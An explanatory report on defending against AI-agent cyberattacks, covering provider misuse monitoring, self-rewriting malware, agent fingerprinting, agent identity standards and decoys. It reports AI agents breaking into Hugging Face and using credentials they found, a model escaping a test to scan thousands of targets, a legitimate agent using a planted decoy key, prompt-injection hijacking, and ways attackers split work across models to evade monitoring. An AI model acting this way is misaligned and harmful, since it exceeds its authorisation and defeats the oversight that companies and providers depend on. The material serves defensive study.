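A model provider, meaning a company that runs a model for others, receives the text each customer's agent sends to the model, including many of the results that tools return. The provider can check for misuse with a classifier, an AI system trained to score requests and responses for signs of prohibited activity, such as writing malware. If the score is high, the provider can block the response or send the conversation to an investigator. The provider can also look for patterns across an account or a group of linked accounts. A request to scan a network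 for weaknesses might come from a tester the network's owner has hired, but this is much less likely when linked accounts make the same request about thirty unrelated organisations.

According to Anthropic's *attack navigator*, the company banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat investigators both helped find them. Provider monitoring evidently catches a lot of misuse, though the figure excludes attackers it missed. Google has also disabled accounts tied to AI-run campaigns and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards, according to SecurityBrief, a technology news site.

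The provider sees the victim's machine only through what the agent reports back, and usually cannot check whether the machine's owner agreed to the test. Sometimes the account an attacker uses belongs to the victim. In one intrusion that SecurityBrief describes, an attacker entered a company's cloud environment with an exposed GitHub token, switched on its AI services and asked for more graphics hardware to keep unauthorised AI work running. This could look to the cloud provider like a customer expanding its use of AI. The customer was better placed to notice the intrusion, provided somebody checked for services that no employee had requested.

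Provider monitoring also reduces privacy. To find a few attackers, a classifier has to process everyone's conversations, which contain source code, business plans and medical questions. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of a provider's one million accounts are malicious, and its classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be false alarms. Staff who read the flagged conversations to identify the attackers would mostly be reading innocent customers' private work. Security researchers would probably be over-represented among the false alarms, since their legitimate requests resemble an attacker's.

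None of this applies to open models that attackers download and run on their own hardware. There is no account to ban, and no provider sees the prompts. If attackers rent the hardware, the hosting company may know who is paying and how much computing they use, but it has less information than a company that runs the model itself. Open models are also becoming good enough for the difficult parts of an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that in April 2026 the open model GLM-5.1 scored higher than Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of finding and analysing software vulnerabilities. Providers therefore have the clearest view of attackers who have not yet had a strong reason to switch to open models.

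### Why agents strain these methods

Traditional malware contains its instructions, so analysts who have one copy can work out what the others will do and write a signature for them. In June 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, documented LAMEHUG, a program that Russian state-sponsored attackers used against Ukrainian targets. It instead got its commands from a large language model during the attack, so an analyst who examined the file beforehand would not have found all of them in it.

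Google documented another such program, PROMPTFLUX, later in 2025. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, it contains a prompt for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. Any change to a file changes its hash, so a signature based on the last hour's hash would no longer match. Google has since described PROMPTSPY, which uses a model to interpret the infected system's state and generate commands to suit it.

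These programs show that attackers have tried the idea. They are weaker evidence that it works, since asking a model for new code doesn't guarantee that the code will run or that detectors will miss it. The method also creates a new trace, because malware that depends on an outside model has to contact it. A connection to an AI service is worth investigating if it comes from a machine that isn't expected to use one, and the provider can cut off the account behind the requests. To steal files, the program also still has to open them and send them somewhere, however often it rewrites itself.

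Varied behaviour is a problem for baselines as well as signatures. Human attackers develop habits, such as preferring certain tools or working in a certain order, and defenders learn to recognise them. An agent can take a different route at each target, which leaves defenders fewer patterns to learn. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect agents to keep some activity below the level that triggers an alert. This is largely a forecast so far. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left some 17,600 recorded actions, and CISA's advice to look for bursts of activity suggests that many attackers still prefer speed to stealth.

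Intruders can also use the same tools as a company's authorised agents. In the s1ngularity attack, the malware tried to use coding agents that developers had already installed. The more agents a company uses, the less any one of them stands out. Canale and Soulis cite an industry survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments. About half had at least one MCP server, which gives agents access to tools and data, and 43% had two or more AI coding environments. On such machines, software that reads many files and runs commands late at night is already normal. A baseline of normal behaviour is more useful when the defender knows which agent it describes, but that requires a reliable way to identify agents.

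The last difficulty is that attackers can divide work among several models and providers. The attacker in Mexico used both Claude and OpenAI's models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that attackers in another campaign gave reconnaissance to the open model DeepSeek and more demanding work, such as assessing vulnerabilities, to Claude. Anthropic could have seen at most the work given to Claude.

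Jones and colleagues measured a related effect in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. When they split the writing of malicious code between Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus, they succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models separately. Both models are now old, and the experiment did not measure how often the providers' monitoring would have noticed the requests.

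### Can defenders recognise an agent by its habits?

Agents that vary their methods may still have habits that are harder to change. Researchers have looked for these habits in network traffic, code and the commands agents run. Identifying an agent or its model from such traces is called fingerprinting.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined encrypted traffic between users and agents in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size and timing of the data visible. For instance, a web search followed by a summary produces two bursts of data, while generating an image produces a wait and then one large burst. The researchers divided each traffic recording into short slices, counted the packets and bytes in each, and trained a neural network to recognise 50 agents from these counts.

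The system achieved an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision (the share of identifications that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases the system finds), and a perfect score is 1. When the test included agents absent from the training data, the median score stayed above 0.80. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompts to bring out each agent's characteristic functions, so everyday use would probably be harder to classify. The method also requires access to the traffic between the user and the agent, which the victim of an attacker-run agent doesn't have.

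The same traffic also reveals a lot about the people who use the agents. Zhang and colleagues tried to guess which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from the mix of agents they used. The correct group was among their top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, and for 69.1% in a study with 49 real participants. An employer that monitored traffic to find agents could learn more about its staff than it intended.

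Individual models may be recognisable too. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) computed 176 statistics from the encrypted traffic of ten fairly small open models and found distinctive timing and streaming patterns. But the type of prompt also affected response timing, so patterns learned on one kind of task may identify a model less reliably on another.

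Coding agents leave a different sort of evidence, in the code they write and the text that accompanies it. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from five agents. A classifier using 41 features of the code and text reached an F1 score of 97.2%. This average somewhat overstates how well the classifier recognises each agent, because OpenAI's Codex produced almost two thirds of the sample and was easy to recognise. The classifier identified only 57% of the 458 pull requests from Claude Code, the rarest of the five. In *AgenTag* (2026), the score likewise fell from 0.96 when common agents counted for more to 0.84 when all agents counted equally.

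Ghaleb found that the way agents described their changes distinguished them better than the code itself. The most useful feature was how often an agent wrote multiline commit messages, the notes attached to each change. A product update could suddenly change this habit, and Ghaleb did not test whether a classifier trained on older pull requests still works on newer ones. The classifier also only had to identify which of five agents had written harmless code, so its score doesn't show how well the method would separate agents from people or malicious code from ordinary work.

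Tests with attacking agents come closer to the problem defenders face. A system called Trace identified the model family behind a penetration-testing agent in 98% of sessions from the commands the agent ran. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that this test used one model from each of seven families in a single exercise. Pasquini and colleagues used a harder test, trying their classifiers on scaffolding or types of task that were absent from the training data. With the help of decoy services, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate test, they picked the right scaffolding out of four in 92% of runs, partly from the timing of the agent's behavior. When they told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the models.

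These results are good enough to help investigators link attacks or trace which models attackers prefer. At present, identifying an attacker's model can depend on luck. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's model and scaffolding from files the attacker had accidentally exposed.

A SOC more urgently needs to know whether the activity it sees is hostile. Identifying the model behind an agent doesn't settle this, because employees may use the same model. The researchers also chose from a fixed list of candidates, and a real attacker may use a model too new to be on it. None of these experiments measured how often defenders catch an intruding agent in a working company where staff and authorised agents are also active. A useful field test would report the intrusions missed, the false alarms per day and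 the time to detection. Without such figures, claims about how well agents escape detection rest on forecasts and individual cases.

### Do agents escape detection?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a significant gap between detecting conventional attacks and detecting attacks by agents "appears likely". CISA offered some reassurance in its alert of 30 November, writing that attack frameworks such as ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI do not change attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, or the vulnerabilities they target. The frameworks let attackers move faster, reach more organisations and try more varied routes into each.

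Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that have used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. These activities are therefore still the right ones for defenders to watch for.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. "Stealing credentials" is a tactic, while a signature usually describes the particular file or address an attacker used to steal them. An agent can easily replace the file without changing the tactic. If CISA is right, lists of file hashes will lose value fastest, and rules about what intruders do once inside should stay useful longer.

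Familiar techniques can make an unusual attacker hard to recognise. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) compared the GTG-1002 campaign with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that many detection teams use. The campaign involved 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same number of techniques as many medium-risk attackers used. The catalogue had no entries for much of what set the highest-risk operations apart, such as using AI to organise the steps of an attack, decide what to do next and continue without a person. A team that relied on the catalogue could recognise the individual steps and still underestimate the risk of the operation.

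CISA's evidence also has limits. It comes from intrusions CISA has observed and responded to, so it leaves out any agent that used new tactics and escaped notice. The alert does not say how the victims detected the intrusions or how long that took, and *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Agents also appear to be taking over harder work. Two weeks before the alert, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported Google's finding that an AI framework had turned software flaws into working attacks by itself. That does not require a new tactic, but it could shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use.

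Speed may be the larger problem. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a Palo Alto Networks finding that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 removed data four times as quickly as a year earlier, though this figure covers all attacks, not only those by agents. The intruders at Hugging Face gained administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A detector that needs a day to gather enough evidence could raise the alarm too late, even if it is as accurate against agents as against people.

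## What can an agent's identity reveal?

Companies usually give each employee a separate account so that their logs show who did what, but many have not done the same for their agents.

### Borrowed accounts and shared keys

Suppose an accountant named Priya lets an agent use her account to prepare monthly reports. The log shows that her account deleted a folder of invoices one night. She may have deleted it herself, the agent may have misunderstood an instruction, or a thief may have stolen her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly give agents their own credentials. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. Banks and hospitals depend on non-repudiation when they move money or share health records.

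Other agents use an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service. NIST points out that a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has a copy can use it. If five agents share a key, the service's log doesn't show which of them sent a request, and the owner can't cancel the key for one without stopping the other four. Keys also tend to stay valid for a long time and to be stored unprotected in settings files and logs.

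Someone who steals an agent's key can also escape notice because the agent has a good record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detectors tuned to an agent's normal behaviour may not recognise an impostor until it does something clearly abnormal.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. These percentages depend on who answered and what each organisation counts as an agent, so they are better evidence that key sharing is common than of its exact rate. The paper also cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 of them for every human identity. That count includes all kinds of automated accounts, and agents may be a small share.

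A company could try to restore accountability by having a person approve each new kind of access. But NIST notes that people who receive many such requests start to click "allow" without reading them. The record then shows who clicked, but not whether that person understood what the agent was about to do.

### The parts of an agent ID

An agent ID would give each agent its own name. The version Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose has a persistent identifier, metadata about the agent, a delegation chain and a registry that tracks all of these.

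The *identifier* is a string of characters, like the number on a driving licence. It stays the same over time and across services, whereas a session token lasts for one visit to one service. A defender can therefore use the identifier to connect what an agent did on Monday with what it does on Friday.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to facts a service can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Services would check this identity whenever the agent did something critical. A short lifespan limits what a thief can do with a stolen identity, but it makes it harder to build up a history of the agent. A system can get some of both benefits by keeping the identifier and frequently replacing the token that proves it, much as an employee can keep one staff number but get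 a new door pass each day. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) left open whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with the task.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a format for *metadata* that describes an agent. The metadata must include the agent's type, model and provider, and an identifier for the particular running copy. The issuer signs this information with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the model's name or adds a permission after signing, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the information is unchanged and who issued it, but not that it was true when it was signed.

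The *delegation chain* links the agent to whoever authorised it. Suppose a manager asks a booking agent to arrange a trip, and the booking agent starts a second agent to look for flights:

| Step | Who delegates | Who receives | Permissions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Booking agent | Read calendar, search flights, buy one ticket |
| 2 | Booking agent | Search agent | Search flights |

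Under OIDC-A, a service that receives this chain checks that the steps are in chronological order, that it trusts whoever issued each one, and that the recipient of each step is the delegator of the next. It also checks that no step adds permissions. If the second step included permission to read the manager's email, the service should reject the chain, because the booking agent never had that permission. The service then applies any other limits, such as an expiry time or a maximum number of steps.

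However, OIDC-A makes the full chain optional and requires only the name of the most recent delegator. If the search agent sent only the minimum, the airline would learn that the booking agent had started it, but not that the manager had authorised the trip. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for giving a program limited access to a service, handles a single delegation well but cannot link several. They consider the lack of a deployed standard for checking longer chains to be the central gap in accountability. NIST mentions one specification, Transaction Tokens, intended to carry the original authorisation through a series of people and agents.

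The *registry* records which identifiers exist, who issued them and whether they are still valid. If an agent is compromised, the registry can mark its identifier as revoked, and services that consult the registry will refuse it. This works only if the services keep checking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit an old approval when a system checks permissions only at startup.

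Whoever runs the registry has considerable power, since wrongly revoking an ID could lock a legitimate business out of the services it needs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that the large agent platforms, a group of organisations or a decentralised system could run it. They warn that a more centralised registry would be at greater risk of attack.

An agent ID does not have to reveal a person's name to every service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines identity binding as verifying somebody's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, and stresses that the identity need not be made public. For example, a registry could keep the name and release it only to investigators after an incident.

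### A request from registration to logging

Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate the process with a fictional hospital, Tokenridge General, that uses an agent to submit insurance claims under OIDC-A. The hospital registers the agent with an identity provider, which issues a signed token with the identifier Agent85CTQ. The token lists the hospital as the authorising organisation, OpenModel-7B as the underlying model, Angela Smith as the staff member who delegated authority to the agent, and submitting claims as the only permitted activity.

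The agent then presents the token to an insurer, LLMutual. The insurer's server checks the signature against a trusted registry, which confirms that the ID is genuine and active. Next the server reads the token's scope, meaning the actions the agent has permission to take, which include submitting a claim. It accepts the claim and logs the request under the agent's identifier.

While submitting the claim, the agent also requests the patient's past insurance records. This is outside its scope, so the insurer's security team notices and blocks the agent. The team warns the health sector's information-sharing centre about Agent85CTQ and contacts the hospital, whose name is in the token. The hospital's logs show that the agent had read a malicious prompt and that an attacker had hijacked it.

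Even without an agent ID, the insurer could have refused the request for old records, since ordinary access controls can also limit what an account may read. With the ID, the insurer also knows which agent made the request and whom to call about it. The insurer can't see the prompt that caused the trouble, and the hospital may not know that its agent is making strange requests. The ID lets them combine what each of them knows.

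The example also depends on the attacker asking for something outside the agent's scope. If the malicious prompt had told the agent to submit a false claim, the signature, registry and scope checks would all have passed. The insurer would have had to notice something wrong with the claim itself.

Scopes also need to be fairly specific. Permission to "use the claims system" might cover both new claims and old records, and then the insurer would have had no violation to detect. NIST describes Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets programs ask for narrower permissions than traditional scopes allow. Somebody still has to decide what each agent needs, and Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth has no standard way to match its scopes to agents' abilities.

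### What existing systems prove

Several identity systems are available or under development, and they prove different things. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying software, was in use long before the current interest in agents. Its companion software checks certain properties of a running program before issuing it a short-lived credential. The credential shows which copy of a program is running and where, even if thousands of copies share the same settings, but not what the program may do. Otsuka and colleagues say it "authenticates the container and not the content".

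Web Bot Auth, a protocol from the internet company Cloudflare, lets an organisation sign the web requests its agents send. A website can then verify who operates an agent, but can't distinguish between agents with the same operator.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identifier within an organisation's Microsoft identity system. Administrators can control the agent's access, monitor its activity and revoke its credentials. This works well when one organisation manages everything, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues find that authentication is much weaker between organisations.

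As specified, OIDC-A includes the most information, with fields for the operator, the particular agent, its permissions and the software it runs. The software information relies on *attestation*, cryptographic evidence about a program and the machine it runs on. A service compares this evidence with known good values and checks that it is recent, so nobody can reuse an old result. OIDC-A recommends attestation but does not require it.

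| System | Operator | Particular agent | Permissions | Code it runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Indirectly, through whoever issues the credential | Yes, as a running program | No | Some properties, checked when issuing the credential | Ready for production use, though not designed for agents |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | No | No | No | Cloudflare was implementing it in May 2026 |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Yes, within one organisation | Yes | Yes, as set by administrators | No | Microsoft was implementing it in May 2026, with risk detection in preview |
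| OIDC-A | Yes, if the service trusts the issuer | Yes | Yes, as stated in the token | Only with attestation | One author's proposal from September 2025 |

Even good attestation would leave much of an agent's behaviour unverified. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider it feasible for model providers to attest to agents in controlled cloud environments, but this was not yet common or standardised in May 2026. Verifying everything an agent does as it runs is harder, because the agent keeps calling tools, starting other agents and reading new material. A prompt injection can redirect an agent without changing its code or model, so the attestation would remain accurate even while the agent followed the attacker's instructions.

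Standards for agent identity were still unsettled in late 2026. Despite its name, OIDC-A does not come from the OpenID Foundation, which produced the widely used OpenID Connect login standard and has a community group working on AI and identity. In a March reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the identity infrastructure that agents rely on as "still maturing". Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reported that nobody had ratified a single agent identity standard by mid-2026.

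NIST has published advice on agent identity but no finished guide. Its February concept paper proposed a demonstration in business settings that would lead to a practical guide, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Shaping the future of AI security*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and in October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in its series on agent identity. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a description of a conference session on 10 November, calls the demonstration project "planned". That month NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called it "potential" and invited comments on whether a demonstration was the right approach.

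### Four signals for defenders

Agent IDs can help defenders notice when an agent acts *outside its declared scope*, as in the insurance example. This signal is fairly easy to interpret because the service compares a request with a written limit rather than an estimate of normal behavior. It could expose a hijacked agent or a control incident, but it wouldn't distinguish between them. It can also produce false alarms if the owner gives an agent a new job and forgets to update its permissions.

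A *departure from the agent's own baseline* can reveal misuse even when the agent stays within its permissions. If Agent85CTQ usually submits forty claims a day and suddenly submits forty a minute, the insurer has reason to investigate, even though the agent is allowed to submit them. If several agents shared a key, the same burst might be hard to spot among the others' requests. Microsoft's system already flags failed access attempts, spikes in sign-ins and use of unfamiliar resources, and administrators can mark an agent as "confirmed compromised". A new model or a changed prompt can also suddenly alter an agent's behaviour. If the metadata records the agent's version, defenders can at least check whether an update coincided with the change.

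A *missing or invalid ID* can also be informative. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest watching for broken delegation chains, credentials whose origin nobody can verify, and repeated attempts to re-register. They also recommend tracking the ratio of identified to unidentified traffic, since a sudden change could mean an automated attack is under way.

A missing ID is stronger evidence that an agent is hostile when more legitimate agents carry IDs. Suppose attackers' agents never carry them. If 10% of legitimate agents do, lacking an ID is only about 1.1 times as common among attackers' agents as among legitimate ones. At 50% adoption it is twice as common, and at 95% it is twenty times as common. But if one agent in 1,000 is hostile, even at 95% adoption only about one in 51 agents without an ID would be hostile. A service could reasonably log these agents more closely or limit how many requests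 they can make, but blocking them all would mostly hurt legitimate users.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that IDs would be useful even if only a plurality of agents carried them. This is more plausible for scope and baseline checks than for judging agents without IDs, because those checks work for each identified agent regardless of how many others have IDs.

Finally, defenders can look for *the same identifier in several incidents*. Imagine that Agent85CTQ makes three odd requests at each of four insurers. Each insurer might dismiss its three as a glitch, but twelve odd requests from one agent would deserve an investigation. The insurers would need some way to share what they saw (see "How do warnings reach other organisations?"). The identifier also has to belong to one agent. If it identifies only the operator, as in Web Bot Auth, a match could link thousands of unrelated agents.

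After an incident, investigators can use the same records to find out which services an agent contacted and which other agents it started. This helps them decide where to look for further damage.

### Where identity checks fail

Attackers who run agents on their own machines have no reason to register them, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most of these agents to have no ID. IDs will therefore be most common among agents that businesses deploy or that model providers host. These IDs can help defenders recognise legitimate traffic and detect misuse of registered agents, but they give little direct information about attackers who don't register their agents.

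Agents that use an ordinary web browser are also difficult to identify. An agent that contacts a service through an API, the channel that services provide for other software, can attach a token to every request. A browser may have no standard place to put one, and the agent's clicks can look like a person's. This is a particular problem for consumer services when customers let agents log in as them. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for secure logins, is in the early stages of exploring agent credentials tied to a user's identity.

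Attackers can also steal tokens. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token is useful. A method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a copied token much harder to use, because the sender must also sign each request with a private key tied to the token. DPoP gives much less protection if the thief controls the machine where the agent runs.

Some attackers will change identifiers often, just as they already change internet addresses, so that no single identifier builds up much history. Registries can make this harder by checking who is applying, but the checks create more work for everyone else. Otsuka and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that anyone with a model's files can run many copies at once. They argue that nobody can guarantee an identifier belongs to only one copy without tying it to particular hardware.

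For companies that deploy agents, the most serious limit of an ID is that a hijacked agent keeps it, and it stays valid, as would have happened with the developers' own coding agents in the s1ngularity attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem with an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad permission to change files, so it does both, even though the insider has no authority to delete the logs. An ID would correctly show which agent deleted them, but to see that the request was improper, the company would also need to know who made it and what that person was allowed to ask for.

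In a control incident, an agent can also defeat identity checks by not presenting its ID. If it finds a working password, it can log in with that instead, and the service's log will then show the password's owner. Even a perfect ID for each of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have helped only if the agents had presented it or the platform had refused requests without one.

### Should critical infrastructure require agent IDs?

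Developers have little reason to issue agent IDs until services check them, and services have little reason to check them until many agents have them. To solve this problem, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that operators of critical infrastructure, starting with healthcare and finance, require an ID from every outside agent that uses their systems. They doubt that operators will do this voluntarily and suggest that governments mandate it, pay for it, or both.

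Their case rests partly on the harm that attacks on these sectors can do. They cite figures showing that more than half of ransomware attacks in 2025 hit critical infrastructure, and a study that associated ransomware attacks on hospitals with a 34–38% rise in deaths among their patients. These figures show why better detection would be valuable, but not that agent IDs would provide it. They also argue, more practically, that hospitals, insurers and banks exchange a lot of data through APIs, where IDs work best, and are large enough customers to influence the companies that make agents.

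Existing law would provide a starting point for identifying agents. US rules already require healthcare systems to assign each user a unique name or number, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues think regulators could extend this requirement to agents. Banks must already verify who their customers are, and a similar check could link an agent to the person responsible for it.

Cost is a strong objection, especially for small hospitals and other operators with little money for security. They would need software to read the IDs, and to benefit fully they would need better logging, new access controls and staff who can investigate the results. A hospital that bought only the software could meet the legal requirement but detect very little. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore suggest grants, direct payments or tax credits.

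Incompatible standards would add to the cost of a government mandate. Mittelsteadt and colleagues count dozens of competing frameworks with no clear leader, and Otsuka and colleagues find that commercial products also use incompatible credentials and delegation rules. If governments imposed a mandate now, each operator would have to support several formats or turn away agents it couldn't identify. If governments chose one format too early, they could lock in a design that handles long delegation chains badly. Waiting is also risky, because companies may become attached to their own systems. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want operators to work with NIST and other standards bodies on a common baseline before that happens.

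An agent with a persistent identifier is easier to track across services, and so is the person who uses it. For example, if a patient's agent contacted a clinic, a pharmacy and an insurer, anyone who could combine their logs might guess the diagnosis. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that delegation chains can also reveal an organisation's structure and how it works. Investigators want to keep detailed records for a long time, but European data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they collect. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs could let an agent prove that it has permission, for example to make a payment, without revealing who gave the permission. But they add complexity, and few organisations use them for this purpose.

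A mandate would also not determine who pays when an identified agent causes harm. Otsuka and colleagues find that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. An ID can identify the hospital, the model provider and the employee who delegated the task, but courts or lawmakers would still have to decide how to divide responsibility among them.

The arguments for a mandate are mostly forecasts, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues present critical infrastructure as a sensible place to test whether agent IDs have much detection value. This supports a limited trial more than an immediate requirement for every outside agent. They think a standard with only an identifier, basic information about the agent's origin and its current status would be useful. A few insurers and hospitals could try this on their API connections, where the technology is most mature. They could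 then measure how many hijacked agents the ID checks helped catch, how many legitimate requests they blocked and how much staff time they took.

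## How do decoys expose agents?

An agent with a valid ID or a stolen password can be hard to notice because it uses the same systems as everybody else. Defenders can set up something nobody has a reason to use, such as a spare server or a password that opens nothing, and watch for anyone who touches it. This works even if they don't know who the intruder is, which model it runs on or how it got in. The idea is much older than AI agents. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Clifford Stoll used bait in 1986 to track a West German hacker who had broken into computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

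### Why contact with a decoy is strong evidence

Suppose a company's file server handles 10,000 logins a day. An intruder who logs in once with a stolen password adds one entry to the log, and most of the odd entries in that log will be harmless. A decoy server should have no logins, so if the intruder logs in there, that entry will be the only one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect decoys to produce almost no false positives.

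How often decoys raise false alarms depends on how well the company knows its own software. Many companies run vulnerability scanners, which connect to every machine on the network to look for known flaws, and these will connect to the decoys too. A misconfigured backup program may do the same, and an employee may open a decoy file called "salaries" out of curiosity. If a misconfigured program touches a decoy once a week and a real intruder does so once a year, about 52 of every 53 alerts will be false. The security team can remove most false alerts by fixing the program and setting the decoy to ignore the scanner, which is much easier than working out what is normal on a busy server. However, the decoy will then also ignore an intruder who takes over the scanner.

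Decoys on the open internet attract far more harmless traffic. Slides presented to the IETF, an internet standards body, describe a bait website that served more than 969 million different addresses to automated visitors. Alibaba's Qwen crawler, which identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, made about 248 million requests, and OpenAI's GPTBot made about 151 million. A visit shows only that some program found the site, so an attempt to log in or exploit a flaw is much better evidence of an attack.

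A company's own AI agents can also cause false alarms. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put a legitimate agent on the same test system as several attacking agents and gave it the correct key for the records it needed. In one run, the legitimate agent looked at a debugging page, found a decoy key that looked leaked, and used it instead of its own. The system then cut off its access. In another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy key but didn't use it.

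Ghifiardi counts the first case as a false positive because the agent was working for its owner. But an owner would probably want to know that an agent uses keys it happens to find, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse.

### What each kind of decoy can catch

An internet-facing honeypot mostly attracts attackers who scan widely for easy targets. It can show their methods, but it doesn't show that anyone has entered the company's real network. It could also catch an agent that has escaped from a test and started probing other people's systems, as one of Anthropic's models did when it scanned about 9,000 targets.

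An alarm from a decoy inside the network is more urgent than one from a decoy outside it, because whoever touched the inner decoy is already past the outer defences. Intruders rarely land on the machine they want, so they have to search the network, where they may find a decoy database or file server. The same decoy can catch a legitimate agent that has strayed from its task.

Honeytokens can raise an alarm even after a thief has left the network. If the malware in the s1ngularity attack had collected a fake cloud key along with the real ones, the fake would have alerted its owner as soon as someone tried it, wherever they were. Honeytokens are also hard for an intruder to check because, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out, the only way to test a password is to use it, which sets off the alarm if it is a honeytoken.

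Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents that lets researchers watch how people probe and exploit AI systems. Such a network could give early warning of new ways to hijack agents, but it can't show whether anyone has used those methods against a particular company.

| Decoy | Attacker-run agent | Hijacked agent | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing honeypot | If it scans widely for targets | Only if the attacker turns it against outsiders | Only if it leaves its own network and probes others |
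| Decoy inside a network | Once it has entered and starts exploring | If the attacker sends it beyond its normal work | If it explores outside its assigned scope |
| Honeytoken | When it opens or uses the item | When it opens or uses the item | When it uses a credential nobody gave it |
| Decoy agent | If it attacks other agents | Shows how attackers try to hijack agents | Unlikely |

Internal decoys and honeytokens might have helped at Hugging Face. Tracebit, which sells decoys, lists points in the break-in where its products could have raised an alert, including when the agents searched Hugging Face's Amazon cloud account for secrets. This is a vendor's view in hindsight. Hugging Face gave the alerts it did get too low a priority. An alert from a decoy would have been easier to rank as serious, but somebody would still have had to respond to it on a weekend.

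### Palisade's honeypot for AI agents

Honeypots can also help researchers find out whether attackers are using AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, put on the open internet for this purpose. The team started with Cowrie, free software that imitates an SSH server (SSH is a protocol for typing commands on a remote machine). They made it appear to run a vulnerable version of SSH, and changed its default users and standard replies to make it more convincing. They used ten internet addresses in several countries, chose domain names that sounded sensitive, and listed the servers on search engines popular with hackers.

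Most visitors to such a server are programs that repeat a fixed attack (bots), and a few are people. Reworr and Volkov combined two tests to pick out AI agents.

Reworr and Volkov's first method used prompt injection. They placed text in the login message, in the output of common commands and in some of the files, instructing any language model that read it to do something unrelated to the attack, such as run a made-up command. Bots would ignore the text because they don't process language. If a visitor complied, further text might instruct it to name the first US president or write a poem about its original purpose on the server. In trials on an agent that used GPT-4o, Reworr and Volkov had found that agents were more likely to perform a small extra task than to reveal their instructions, so they had the honeypot present the task first.

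A person could read the same text and follow its instructions, so the second test measured response time. Palisade's own agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read a message and type an answer. Most bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed alone would not identify an agent. Palisade counted a visitor that followed the instructions as a possible agent, and one that also replied quickly as a confirmed agent.

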